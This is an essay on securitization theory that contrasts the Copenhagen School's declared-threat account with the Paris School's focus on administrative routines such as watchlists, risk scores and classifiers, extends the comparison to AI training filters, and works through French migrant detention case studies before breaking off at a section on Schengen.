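# Security through Administrative Routine, and Whether AI Filters Could Exclude Rival Values without a Declared Threat

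## Two accounts of how something becomes a security matter

Securitization is the process by which governments and other authorities come to handle an issue or a group as a security matter. Scholars of international relations disagree about how it usually happens, and two imaginary cases illustrate the disagreement. In one, a minister tells parliament that a certain group threatens the nation's survival and asks for special powers against it. In the other, an official fills in a form to add a name to a database, and some weeks later an airline's computer blocks that person's boarding pass. Only the first case involves a public claim that others can accept or reject.

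The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, built its theory on cases like the minister's. The Paris School, whose best-known members are Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, holds that work like the official's does more to turn people into security problems. The disagreement developed around the Cold War and European borders, but it also applies to artificial intelligence, because AI developers sort text and requests with filters that resemble the database much more than the speech.

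### A threat declared and accepted

The Copenhagen theory came out of an argument over what "security" should cover. During the 1980s, many scholars wanted to extend it beyond armies to poverty, pollution and migration. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the theory to a 1989 working paper in which Wæver challenged both sides' assumptions that security threats exist as such before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better.

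Wæver disputed the idea that threats come before talk. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's study of speech acts, utterances that do something in the world as well as describe it. When a bride says "I do" at her wedding, her words help to make a marriage rather than report on one. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that "security" works in the same way when a state's representative says it. The speaker moves a matter into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block it.

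Threats can still be real under this theory. Wæver allowed that a state facing a foreign army needs military strength, whatever words its leaders choose. The theory is about how a society picks out some dangers for special treatment, and these need not be the largest ones. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Governments have used terrorism, not traffic, to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

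In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) set out the full theory, which joined the speech act to Buzan's earlier work on five sectors of security: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Their sequence starts when a *securitizing actor* declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The actor is usually a person with authority, such as a minister, because an audience is more likely to believe someone with authority. The valuable thing, the *referent object*, is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community, a form of government or a ruling ideology. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the research, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) also use the term *referent subject* for whatever poses the threat. In the minister's speech, the nation is the referent object and the unwanted group is the referent subject.

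The threat has to be *existential*. Wæver reasoned that some dangers, if not met, would leave a political community unable to decide anything else for itself, so they take priority over every other question. An invasion could replace the government, whereas a failed harvest is a problem for the ministry of agriculture. The actor uses this priority to justify *exceptional measures*, meaning steps that normal procedure would forbid or slow down, such as emergency powers or the use of force.

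So far the actor has only made what the Copenhagen School calls a *securitizing move*. Securitization also requires an *audience* to accept the move. The audience may be the general public, a parliament, or a much smaller group of politicians or generals. If it refuses, the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people can go on arguing about it.

Wæver's main example shows that declaring a security threat can be powerful but can also fail. The communist governments of Eastern Europe treated social contact with the West as a danger to their system's survival, which gave them a pretext to act against anyone who went too far. People who wanted change therefore kept their demands below the level that would provoke this response, and Western diplomats tried to raise that level through negotiation. This stopped working in the final crisis of 1989, when nobody in the ruling elites would step forward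 to issue the call to order. Earlier that year, Wæver had written that invoking security is risky because a ruler who stakes sovereignty on one challenge could lose it. Since a declaration can fail in public, rulers have some reason to use it sparingly.

The theory is also weakest in its treatment of the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that the 1998 book requires only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make it possible to justify emergency measures, and offers no way to measure resonance. Different audiences can also reach different conclusions. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win public support for the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament. The survey suggests looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act, which in Blair's case was Parliament. This is a sensible solution, though it shifts attention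 from what a society believes to who authorizes action.

The last step in the sequence is also loosely defined. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, from 2003, in which a successful speech act makes possible a *call* for urgent and exceptional measures. Read strictly, this definition does not require that the measures be taken. If a government persuaded its public that some movement threatened the nation, then dealt with it through the ordinary courts, the movement would still count as securitized.

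Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde mostly thought securitization was bad because it narrows the room for dissent, and they preferred *desecuritization*, the return of an issue to normal bargaining. Some critics reply that a few problems, including climate change, deserve emergency treatment. Both positions assume a visible step from normal politics to emergency.

In the database case, nobody made a speech about the person who missed the flight, no audience agreed to anything, and the official followed the rules. A defender of the Copenhagen account can answer that the speech came earlier, perhaps many years earlier, and led to the database. That must be true of some databases, but we would need historical evidence, not a definition, to establish whether it is true of most.

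### The Paris School

The Paris School began with research on police and border cooperation in Europe. Bigo (1992) edited *L'Europe des polices et de la sécurité intérieure*, a volume on European policing in the years when governments were preparing to drop passport checks at their shared borders under the Schengen agreements. *Polices en réseaux* (Bigo, 1996) followed the rise of liaison officers, the police whom one country posts abroad to work with another's, and of cross-border networks of people and technology. Bigo wanted to know who controls the people who control everyone else. Huysmans studied similar questions through the European Union's handling of migration. The school's name has since also become an acronym, which the handbook chapter *What is a PARIS Approach to (In)securitisation?* expands to Political Anthropological Research for International Sociology.

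The Paris school took most of its tools from two French thinkers. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu supplied the idea of a *field*, an arena in which people in related trades compete for standing and for the authority to define what their work is about. Police forces, intelligence services and border agencies form such a field, and they compete partly over which dangers deserve attention. The historian and philosopher Michel Foucault supplied the idea that much governing happens through categories, expert knowledge and technique, without anyone giving a dramatic order. A researcher who follows Foucault looks at how officials see people, what vocabulary and instruments they use, and what kinds of person ("irregular migrant", "high-risk traveller") their work produces. In a more recent article in the journal *Foucault Studies*, Bigo argues that policies built on suspicion lead to "lists of persons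 of interest", and that the categories of people under suspicion keep growing. The Copenhagen and Paris accounts overlap, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka warn against treating the schools as entirely separate. They differ most plainly over whether a researcher should look first at speech or at the routine work of officials.

### Lists, scores, thresholds and classifiers

Four devices are common in the office. The simplest is the *watchlist*, a register of named people or groups to whom a restriction applies automatically. Someone has to decide to add a name, but no further decision is needed. An airport clerk, for example, does not judge the traveller and may not know why the screen shows a refusal. The typical errors are clerical, such as confusing two people who share a name, or keeping an entry after the reason for it has gone because removing it is no one's job.

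A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely someone is to belong to an unwanted class, such as people who will overstay a visa. A program calculates it from recorded features of the person, weighted by how closely each was associated with the unwanted outcome in past cases. Unlike a watchlist, which covers only people somebody has already picked out, a risk score can be calculated for people no official has heard of.

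A score leads to action only if it is above a cut-off, called the *threshold*. If the threshold is 70, a traveller who scores 71 is taken to a side room and one who scores 69 walks through, although the program rates them almost the same. Raising the threshold stops fewer innocent people but misses more offenders, and lowering it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many wrongful stops are acceptable to avoid missing one offender, even if the decision looks like a technical setting.

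An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a million people cross a border and 100 of them belong to the unwanted class. At the chosen threshold, the system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else, or 9,999 people, for a total of 10,089. The officers may regard the system as 99 percent accurate, since it classifies about 99 percent of all travellers correctly. But more than 99 percent of the people it flagged were flagged by mistake, and no minister has spoken against any of them.

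A *classifier* is a program that assigns an item to a category, for instance safe or unsafe text. Many classifiers give each item a score and categorise it by whether the score passes a threshold. Developers commonly build a classifier by collecting examples, having people label them, and letting the program find patterns that distinguish the labels. Any political judgement then lies in the instructions to the labellers and in the choice of threshold. AI companies use classifiers as *pretraining filters*, which remove text before an AI model learns from it, and as *guardrails*, which check, and can block, what goes into or comes out of a model already in use.

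Not all of this sorting is security work. An email program can filter out advertisements without treating the advertisers as dangerous. Wæver complained in 1995 that widening the idea of security would make it cover the entire political agenda, and his complaint has some force against calling every filter an instrument of security. The Paris account is more convincing where the operators use a device to guard against a danger and the people it catches bear the consequences of being treated as dangerous.

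### Declared enemies or filtered text

Suppose that advanced AI one day lets a few people in a government or company decide which values shape the long-term future, and that their choice becomes very hard to reverse (a condition known as lock-in). Other people's values would then lose out. Would those people be declared enemies, or would they only be filtered out?

A religious community might believe that people should not extend their lives by technical means. In a *declared exclusion*, a government announces that this teaching threatens humanity's survival and forbids AI systems to pass it on. In a *routine exclusion*, a classifier rates the community's writings as harmful medical advice, a pretraining filter drops them, and later AI systems help write laws and schoolbooks as if hardly anyone had held the view. This can happen even if the engineers don't dislike the community or have never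 heard of it.

It isn't obvious whether being declared an enemy is worse than being filtered out of a dataset. A declared enemy may face prison or emergency powers, but it knows it is in a conflict and can look for allies or propose a moral trade, a bargain in which each side gives up what matters less to it for what matters more. A group filtered out of a dataset may be safe but have nobody to bargain with.

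Four questions help to tell the two routes apart. They appear in neither school's work and come from laying the two definitions side by side:

1. Did anyone publicly name a threat?
2. Did anyone suspend the ordinary rules?
3. Who decided: political leaders, or officials and engineers?
4. Could those excluded find out?

The minister and the official give opposite answers to almost every question. Real cases will be less clear, partly because the Copenhagen definition covers more than a minister speaking at a podium. An audience of generals can accept a threat in private, so the lack of a public declaration does not prove that nobody made one. The second question is hard to settle for a similar reason, since under the 2003 definition a call for exceptional measures is enough, even if they are never adopted. The answer also depends on the date, because an emergency law that stays in force for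 twenty years has become one of the ordinary rules.

The answer to the third question is weak evidence on its own, because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde count bureaucracies and pressure groups among the possible securitizing actors. An agency head who warns the public of a mortal danger therefore fits the Copenhagen account. Evidence that officials or engineers exclude people as part of their normal work, without having to persuade outsiders, points to the Paris account.

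The answer to the fourth question is a matter of degree, because a person can learn that an exclusion has happened without learning why or who decided it. The traveller at the airport learns of the refusal, but perhaps nothing more. The religious community might not learn even that much, because no one is turned away when an AI model is trained without the community's books.

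## The theory: how routine can produce insecurity without a declaration

If nobody has to declare a threat, something else must explain why officials come to treat a group as dangerous. Bigo points to the agencies that do security work and their need for money and missions. Huysmans points to the agencies' tools and procedures. The two accounts fit together fairly well, although critics doubt that either can explain what counts as security or who is responsible for it.

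### From terrorists to migrants

Bigo's best-known article, *Security and Immigration* (2002), has been cited 3,287 times, according to his University of Liverpool profile. It argues that migration stayed on the security agenda largely because it suited the people whose job is to manage risk and fear. Researchers and campaigners had spent about ten years showing how politicians and journalists turned migration into a security problem, but this had made little difference. Bigo disagreed with the many critics who assumed that the problem lay in language and that people would change their minds once they noticed what they were doing.

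The security professionals in Bigo's field include police, border, intelligence and customs officers, soldiers, and the staff of private companies that sell surveillance technology. They compete for budgets and missions. This competition became harder after the Cold War ended because intelligence services and some soldiers needed a new role. Bigo (2024), in *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security*, adds that an agency can compete by pushing its own priorities or by refusing to take charge of a problem it doesn't want. The label given to a problem helps determine which agency handles it. A police force may treat violence as crime or terrorism while an army treats the same violence as war, and Bigo thinks hybrid terms such as "narco-terrorists" show where agencies are fighting over who is responsible.

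Police forces and armies used to have less to fight over. According to *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), most Western states came during the nineteenth century to leave crime and public order to the police and to use their armies abroad, partly because they feared military coups. The division was never complete. France, for instance, kept a military force to police the countryside, and colonial armies put down riots. But during the Cold War most professionals knew whether their work was internal or external security. From the 1970s, police forces increasingly worked abroad against terrorism and organised crime, while soldiers took on peacekeeping and later counter-terrorism at home. Balzacq and colleagues attribute this more to rivalry between agencies than to any dramatic change in crime or violence. Bigo compares the result to a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist,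 on which anyone who follows the inside ends up on the outside.

A person crossing a border now interests agencies of both kinds. In Bigo's account, they place border crossing on a single *continuum* with terrorism and organised crime. The same officers, meetings and databases deal with migrants and terrorists, and this is enough to link the two without anyone claiming that migrants are terrorists. Huysmans, in *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006), mentions governments that list immigration and terrorism together as reasons for introducing identity cards, without establishing any connection between them. Readers of such a list may assume there is one.

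Once agencies treat these problems as related, they can use the legitimacy and methods they gained from fighting one problem to fight another. A service that has caught spies or bombers can draw on the public's trust when it turns to political activists, people who cross borders, or citizens with foreign parents. It can also reuse methods such as computerised databanks, profiling and phone tapping.

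Suppose a police force buys a fingerprint system to identify bombers. Checking a visa applicant's prints then takes little extra work, and an official who decided not to check would have to justify that decision if the applicant later turned out to be dangerous. The checks therefore spread to all visa applicants, although nobody has argued in public that visa applicants resemble bombers.

Rival security professionals can produce a consistent result that none of them planned. Balzacq and colleagues, including Bigo, explain this with Bourdieu's idea of *habitus*, the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their trade and social position. A customs officer and an intelligence analyst may compete for the same money and still share a sense of what a suspicious person looks like.

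The claim about motives is the part of the mechanism most open to doubt. Security professionals tend to say they are responding to new threats, and a growing budget is consistent with both their explanation and Bigo's. But the two explanations predict different things. If Bigo is right, an agency's interest in migrants should rise when it loses an old mission or acquires a new database, even in years when arrivals and attacks do not increase. If the professionals are right, that interest should rise and fall with arrivals and attacks.

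### The ban-opticon and what replaced it

Agencies could hardly run such a system for long if most people hated it. Bigo uses the idea of the *ban-opticon*, a word he adapted from "panopticon", to explain why most people don't. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could never tell whether he was looking. Foucault used it as a model of how people under observation learn to discipline themselves. In *Du panoptisme au Ban-optisme*, Bigo distinguishes this model from George Orwell's Big Brother, who actually controls everyone. Foucault's model left room for resistance, and it was useful to him whether or not anyone had built prisons to Bentham's plan.

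In a ban-opticon, profiling picks out a minority for close attention, and officials stop, detain or turn away people from that minority. Everyone else passes through quickly, and many of them regard the cameras and databases as protection. This would explain how a security measure can survive without an audience accepting an argument for it. Most people have no reason to object, and those who do are few, scattered and often unable to vote in the country that excludes them.

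By 2024 Bigo found this idea "only partly relevant". He still thinks that people who see themselves as good citizens feel protected (a claim that surveys could test). But the ban now reaches large groups beyond foreigners, and he now sees a hierarchy with endless degrees of surveillance and punishment rather than a simple division into banned and free. Several professions also produce suspects at the same time. A police officer and a border guard may search the same European database by different criteria, because one is looking for criminals and the other for people likely to overstay. Bigo calls these cross-border professions *guilds*, and there may be more of them now. *European Security, Borders, Crime and EU Law* (Gaudêncio, Bigo and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on the rise of a "Digital Technology Guild" at eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and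 police databases.

In the revised account, the guilds all follow the same sequence of drawing up lists, predicting behaviour and punishing in advance. Bigo introduces this sequence by comparing security professionals with other people who forecast disasters. Climate scientists look for signs of dangerous change in a whole system and recommend changing how we live, whereas security professionals look for dangerous individuals, so their first product is a list that separates the good from the bad. Both watchlists and lists of trusted travellers do this.

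The next step is to predict what people will do by scoring strangers on how closely they resemble people already under suspicion. The correlations can be weak, and a stranger with a high score may have done nothing wrong. The program's output can also add new names to the lists used for later scoring.

Officials then act on the prediction, for instance by detaining someone or refusing them entry. Bigo calls this *punitive prevention*. Prevention used to mean changing the conditions that lead to crime, which reformers saw as an alternative to coercion, but in the newer sense it means using coercion earlier.

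The "future perfect" in his title is the grammatical tense of "she will have done it". Officials who trust a prediction treat the predicted act as if it had already happened. *The state and surveillance fear and control*, a published conversation between Bigo and Delmas-Marty, opens with a scene from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which a police chief concedes that the people he detains have broken no law. If officials detain a man before he can act, nobody will find out whether he would have acted, so officials cannot tell a false alarm from a success.

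This reverses the presumption of innocence, because each person now has to show there is no reason to suspect them. In *The Banalisation of 'Suspicion'*, Bigo contrasts this preventive security with an older liberal kind, which relied on evidence against an individual and on the criminal courts. He argues that the two kinds undermine each other and that digitised data has sped up the shift towards prevention.

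Bigo describes the shift to pairing suspicion with prediction as a political move, not one caused by computers. He says it was already under way in the late 1990s and that the American "war on terror" accelerated it after September 2001. This is awkward for a theory of routine, because the war on terror was a highly explicit declaration of threat. Bigo's account seems to need declarations, at least to speed up existing routines.

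The theory also suggests that defeating a declared plan may not end the practice. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed Total Information Awareness, a programme to search huge collections of data for signs of terrorism. According to Bigo, the US Senate rejected it, but it continued under the name Terrorism Information Awareness and became a model for many later programmes.

### Security without the word

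Huysmans came to the subject through a conversation in the early 1990s with a colleague who wanted to study whether the danger from migration was real or imagined. The question made him uneasy because either answer would treat migrants as people whose dangerousness needs assessing. When we think about refugees in humanitarian terms, we can feel compassion for them or see them as people with rights, but when we think about them in security terms, we start from distrust, even when we conclude that they are harmless.

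His best example is a five-year plan that the British Home Office announced in July 2004. Its priorities included more community support officers, electronic tagging, wider use of fixed-penalty notices, lower spending on asylum, and electronic surveillance at ports and borders aimed at terrorists and illegal immigrants. The government presented the plan as a break with the "1960s consensus on law and order", and could include asylum in it without calling asylum seekers a threat.

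Huysmans acknowledges that the Home Office was responsible for both crime and asylum, so its plans would naturally mention both, and he admits that this interpretation "has a lot going for it". He then asks us to imagine asylum in a different plan, about reintegrating people into society, protecting liberty and catching fraud by high earners. That plan wouldn't call asylum seekers a threat either, but officials and readers would approach them differently. Huysmans concludes that an issue can become a security question through the other issues it is grouped with. He calls a policy area where this has happened, through institutions as well as words, a *domain of insecurity*.

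The example is modest evidence. Huysmans compares a real list with an imaginary one, and the comparison does not show whether officials treated asylum seekers differently after July 2004. The plan was also a public document from a government department, so it is closer to a minister's speech than to a clerk's database. The example does show that a text can place people among dangers without containing the claim that Copenhagen theorists look for.

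Huysmans also describes security as a *technique of government*, and this part of his argument applies to the database. He uses "technique" in three senses at once: a skill that people acquire through training, a set way of proceeding, and an arrangement of things according to a plan. An airport passport hall has all three. The officers are trained in what to look for, every passenger goes through the same steps, and the layout directs citizens of the European Union into one queue and everyone else into another. Huysmans takes the example of the queues from the political scientist William Walters. The passengers sort themselves by whether they belong to Europe, without anyone in the hall arguing about who does.

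Huysmans points out that officials often have their tools before politicians identify a problem. An agency already has its computers, forms and trained staff when a new issue arrives, and it tends to describe the issue in terms that these can handle. An agency with a good identity database, for example, is likely to see an increase in asylum claims as a problem of identification. Even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a clear case of declared emergency, the United States responded with existing hardware and procedures, and with an existing rivalry between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

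One of Huysmans's cases shows how a routine and a declaration can interact. British law let the authorities fine lorry drivers £2,000 for every stowaway in their vehicles. In 2001 a high court judge ruled that the fines were incompatible with the right to a fair trial. David Blunkett, the home secretary, was furious, and a Home Office spokesperson said that people who brought in stowaways had "placed this nation at risk". Huysmans uses the dispute to argue that security language can shift the balance between ministers and judges. The case also suggests that some declarations defend an existing routine instead of starting one, since the fines were already in force and this appeal to national danger came only after the court ruled against them.

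### Where is the act?

Huysmans's article *What's in an act?* (2011) addresses a problem his earlier work left open. He argues that seemingly banal practices and devices, which he calls "little security nothings", now heavily displace the speech acts that people would recognise as political. But he wants to keep the idea of an act, because it contains much of what made the Copenhagen theory a theory about politics. He mainly tries to start a research agenda on what a political act could be when security is spread across so many small practices.

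When a minister declares a threat, opponents know who said it and when, and they can try to persuade the audience to reject it. For the traveller whose boarding pass an airline's computer blocked, it isn't clear whom to argue with, or about what. One official typed in her name. Some years earlier, a committee bought the database, a contractor wrote the software connecting it to the airlines, and a manager decided how long to keep entries. Each of them can truthfully say that they did something small and ordinary.

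People do sometimes contest a routine. In 1999 the aid organisation Médecins sans Frontières objected to NATO's involvement in relief for refugees from Kosovo. As Huysmans tells it, the organisation mainly objected to soldiers doing humanitarian work at all, because it feared that military and humanitarian aims would become hard to separate. Its main dispute was not over whether the refugees were in danger, or whether their safety mattered more than stability in the Balkans. Others could have regarded the arrangement as logistics. A person who sues over a watchlist entry does something similar by forcing officials to defend a routine in public.

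Bigo hopes that many small, everyday refusals could destabilise the whole arrangement. He draws on Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century writer who argued that tyrants depend on their subjects' willingness to serve. Refusal could work for people who know what they are part of, such as an officer who won't apply a profile or a passenger who won't hand over data, but it offers much less to a person who doesn't know that a program has scored her.

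### Speech acts and their context

Some of the doubts about the Copenhagen theory come from scholars who agree that speech matters. In *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), Thierry Balzacq argued that a speaker's words alone can't explain the result. Politicians choose arguments to suit the circumstances, and the outcome depends on what the audience already fears, how much power each side has and what else is going on. He therefore proposed studying securitization more as a strategic practice than as an act completed by saying the words. Five years later, Balzacq and colleagues added physical, technical and historical conditions to these factors, though they still called their approach complementary to the study of speech acts.

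Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, defends the older theory with Austin's distinction between an *illocutionary* act, which a person performs in saying something, and a *perlocutionary* effect, which the person brings about by saying it. If I promise to repay you on Friday, my illocutionary act places me under an obligation as soon as I speak. Whether you feel reassured is a perlocutionary matter and depends on you. Vuori thinks that Balzacq and other sociological critics risk confusing the two. A politician may persuade an audience by declaring a threat, but the declaration can also change the rights and duties that surround an issue, including those between the speaker and the audience.

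It follows that even a failed declaration changes something. If a minister tells parliament that a movement threatens the nation's survival and nobody believes it, members of parliament still have to say whether they agree, the movement has an official accusation to answer, and the minister has a claim to live down. Vuori adds that researchers can identify the illocutionary force of a declaration from the declaration itself, whereas the mixture of causes that led to it can never be fully listed and differs in every country. Studies of what declarations do to their context should therefore be easier to compare than studies of which contexts produce them.

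I think Vuori answers the objection that a theory of speech acts must ignore context. A declaration works only if the right person makes it in the right setting, so context is already part of the theory. Balzacq's question about why some audiences accept a declaration and others don't is still a good one, and answering it requires the kind of research he recommends. But neither has yet explained the database case, because nobody made a declaration to the traveller or about her.

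### Emergencies that became routine

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde anticipated cases like the database in their 1998 book. They argued that when a threat persists for a long time, the sense of urgency becomes part of an institution, so what began as an emergency can continue as routine without any drama. States that have feared invasion for generations keep standing armies and defence ministries, and a minister who asks for money for them only has to say "defence", without proving each time that the country could perish. They suggested that the word "dikes" has the same effect in the Netherlands.

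This reply works well for armies, dikes, and any database that officials built on the authority of the war on terror. Philippe Bourbeau, who named the logic of exception and the logic of routine, has tried to combine the two accounts in a broadly similar way, with each logic mattering at different times.

The reply is less convincing for the continuum. Suppose a parliament accepted emergency measures against terrorists, and ten years later officials use the same measures on asylum seekers. The old declaration explains why the measures exist but not why they have a new target, since no audience ever agreed that asylum seekers threatened anyone's survival. The officials also may not sound as if they are handling an emergency. Balzacq and colleagues observe that security professionals often talk about the natural order of things, or about freedom and democracy, rather than about exceptions.

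Historians who find an early declaration also have to show that it covered the people whom the routine now affects. Huysmans's supporters, in turn, need evidence of an older routine, since they could otherwise assume that one lay behind every declaration.

### What makes a practice a security practice?

Wæver has a more damaging objection to the Paris approach. According to Vuori, he argued in 2015 that treating securitization purely as practice or process would extend the study to every interaction between people, and researchers would end up drawing a map as large as the territory. They would also look for causes instead of assigning responsibility, because a process has no author to hold to account.

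The first half of this objection is hard to answer. Balzacq and colleagues borrow their definition of a practice from the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, who described it as routine behaviour that combines bodily and mental activity, the use of things, know-how and emotion. That definition fits cooking as well as policing, so identifying security practices requires a further criterion.

Who does the work doesn't determine whether a routine is a security practice. A police force runs a payroll, which isn't a security practice in any useful sense, and airline staff who check passports do security work without belonging to a security agency. Balzacq and colleagues treat "security" as a slogan that a dominant group uses to justify who gets protection and who can be sacrificed. But if a practice needs that label to count as security, it also needs speech, and the Home Office's list would no longer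 count. They also say that security practices draw lines between groups and distinguish threat from protection, which comes closer, but tax offices and schools routinely draw lines between groups too.

Bigo's remarks about innocence suggest a narrower test. A practice could count as a security practice if officials treat people as possible dangers because of what they might do, and leave them to show otherwise. Visa profiling would meet this test, but a library fine would not, because it punishes the borrower for something she has done.

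Credit scoring is harder to classify. A bank compares an applicant with past borrowers, treats her as a possible loss and leaves her to prove that she is reliable, yet few people would call the loan desk a security agency. We could exclude credit scoring by requiring that the feared harm be to people's safety and not just to a bank's profits. But then the researcher has to decide what counts as a matter of safety. The Copenhagen School introduced the speech act partly to avoid such decisions, by letting the people under study say what they regard as a threat. The Paris School has reduced the problem of deciding what counts as security but has not solved it, and its claims are strongest in clear cases such as border control and counter-terrorism.

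Vuori's defence of speech acts can help supply a better answer to the objection about responsibility. If an act is anything that changes rights and duties, then adding a name to a register can be an act. Once an official adds the name, the airline must refuse boarding and the traveller loses her permission to fly, whether or not anyone believes she is dangerous. This stretches Vuori's argument beyond declarations of threat, and a strict follower of the Copenhagen School would reply that an act without an existential threat isn't securitization. But adding the name has an author and a date, so it is a candidate for the act missing from Huysmans's account.

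It works less well for risk scores, because no official performs an act directed at the traveller a program flags. The nearest equivalent is the decision to adopt the program and set its threshold, which a committee may have made years earlier with no particular person in mind. The committee is still responsible for that decision, and a critic can contest it if she can find out about it.

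## Case studies of migration control: which came first, the speeches or the routines?

Both theories imply an order of events, which researchers can check against dated records. They have done this most often for European migration control, where ministers made many speeches about threats while officials built up detention centres, databases and border agencies.

A researcher typically picks a country or an agency and builds two timelines. One covers public statements, using ministers' speeches, parliamentary debates and newspaper editorials. The other covers what officials did, using laws, detention figures, minutes of meetings, interviews and workplace observation. If the Copenhagen account is right, the declaration of a threat should come first and unusual measures should follow. If the Paris account is right, officials should already be applying the measures when the speeches begin, and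 the speeches should mostly justify them.

Whether routines continue after the speeches stop is a weaker test. Paris scholars expect them to continue, but so do Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wherever an emergency has become part of an institution. A detention centre that outlasts the minister who championed it therefore fits both theories. The order in which the speeches and routines began is more informative but harder to document. A speech has a date and usually a transcript, whereas officials may follow a practice for years before anyone writes a law about it, so researchers who rely on written records are more likely to find that the speeches came first.

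### Detention in France

In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) traced the timing of both speeches and routines in France from 1990 to 2011. He compared speeches by prime ministers and interior ministers, and editorials in *Le Figaro*, a large right-of-centre newspaper, with changes in the law and in the number of migrants the state detained.

The speeches grew harsher in stages. In January 1990 the Socialist prime minister Michel Rocard said that France could not take in all the misery of the world. His successor, Édith Cresson, organised charter flights in September 1991 to speed up deportations. Neither had yet described migration as a danger to the nation's survival, although a *Le Figaro* editorial in 1990 had warned that the country was close to burning. In November 1991 the interior minister, Philippe Marchand, said that uncontrolled migration would threaten France's fundamental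 national interest. Paul Quilès, who replaced him in April 1992, put irregular immigration on a list of nine security targets.

During the same period, asylum applications in France fell by more than half, from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992. The number of refugees worldwide rose from nine million in 1984 to eighteen million in 1992, and Bourbeau thinks this gave French politicians an opportunity to present migration as a threat. The fall in applications makes it hard to argue that ministers were just reporting a growing problem at home. But it doesn't rule that out, because the ministers were mostly talking about clandestine immigration, and asylum statistics exclude people who enter secretly and never apply.

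In July 1992 the French parliament passed the Quilès law, which recognised the existing practice of detaining migrants. France had about eighty detention centres in the early 1990s and could hold a person in one for up to twenty days. Some were waiting zones for new arrivals, and others were holding centres for people the state wanted to remove. Bourbeau found the procedures in both strikingly similar to those of a prison.

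The strongest declarations came after the right won the 1993 election. In his first speech as interior minister, Charles Pasqua said that France urgently had to combat clandestine immigration or see its national cohesion "explode". He later presented a bill restricting entry and residence as the last chance to save the French model of integration. This is close to a textbook case for the Copenhagen School, because a speaker with authority claimed that the nation's survival was at stake and asked for urgent measures. His successor, Jean-Louis Debré, spoke in similar terms until the Socialists returned to power in June 1997. The new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, described migration in fairly positive terms.

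Detention did not follow the change in tone. France detained about 3,900 migrants in 1992, 5,000 in 1996 and more than 7,000 in 1998. The number rose by about 275 a year between 1992 and 1996, a period that included Pasqua's speeches, and by about 1,000 a year over the next two years, although Debré was still in office for the first part of that time. Officials and legislators also kept adjusting the system in small ways. In 1994 they extended detention to inland railway stations. From 1995 they allowed the Red Cross and some other organisations partial access, and in 2003 parliament raised the maximum stay from 20 to 32 days.

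The later figures are much larger but harder to interpret. Bourbeau reports more than 35,000 detainees in 2000, 45,000 in 2006 and 56,000 in 2011. The 2000 figure is about five times the 1998 figure, and he doesn't explain the jump. It could reflect a real change in policy or a change in how the state counted detainees, so the smaller rise before 1998 is better evidence. Bourbeau also calculates that the number of detainees in 2011 was just under 30 percent of the number of accepted immigrants, which doesn't mean that the state detained that share of the immigrants it accepted.

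Bourbeau concludes that detention helped both to start the securitization of migration in France and to keep it going. The second claim is well supported. The first depends on the fact that the 1992 law recognised something officials were already doing, which shows that detention was older than the law and Pasqua's speeches. But Bourbeau gives no starting date for the practice and no figures from before 1992, and the first speech in his study dates from January 1990. To show that the routine came before any declaration, he would need detention records from the 1980s and a search of speeches from the same years.

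### The East Sea

In February 2001 the crew of a rusting freighter, the *East Sea*, ran it aground near the port of Boulouris on the French Riviera, and the captain fled. The ship carried 910 Turkish Kurds, including 480 children, 200 of them under five. They had spent seven days at sea, packed too tightly to sit down, and many were dehydrated and malnourished.

Bourbeau points out that this was the first large group in recent years to try to enter France by ship, and that public emotion ran high. Jospin had an obvious occasion to declare a threat to the nation, but he did not. Within hours, the authorities turned a military base at Fréjus into an improvised detention centre. They took the passengers there in requisitioned buses and held all of them, with no freedom of movement.

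This exclusion involved public accusations as well as routine. The government and the opposition both denounced the 910 exhausted passengers as illegal immigrants, and Bourbeau argues that this label disqualified any claim to asylum in advance. But nobody said that the passengers endangered France, and no audience had to agree to anything before the buses arrived. Calling someone an illegal immigrant isn't a claim about national survival, so it falls short of a declaration in the Copenhagen sense.

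Parliament had passed the detention law nine years before officials detained the passengers of the *East Sea* in 2001, and for most of the years from 1991 to 1997 interior ministers had described irregular migration as a danger to the country. Officials could treat detention as the normal response because of that law and those speeches. The *East Sea* is therefore better evidence of a routine that rested on earlier declarations than of one that needed none. Still, officials were already detaining some people before most of those speeches, so they might have acted the same way without them.

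It is also unclear how ordinary the routine was. Detention centres were normally in airports, ports and railway stations, and turning a barracks into one overnight was an improvisation. In March 2010 a new measure allowed the state to create a detention centre wherever it found undocumented migrants. Bourbeau doesn't connect this measure to Fréjus, but it would have made what happened there routine.

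Boswell (2007), in *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*, mentions that the Italian government, by contrast, declared a state of emergency in March 2002 after a ship carrying 928 Iraqi Kurds reached Sicily. The group at Fréjus was almost the same size, so the number of arrivals can't explain why only Italy declared an emergency. Other things had changed between the two landings, including the attacks of September 2001. Boswell doesn't report what happened to the passengers in Sicily, so her example doesn't show whether they fared any worse than the people at Fréjus.

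### Schengen and its database

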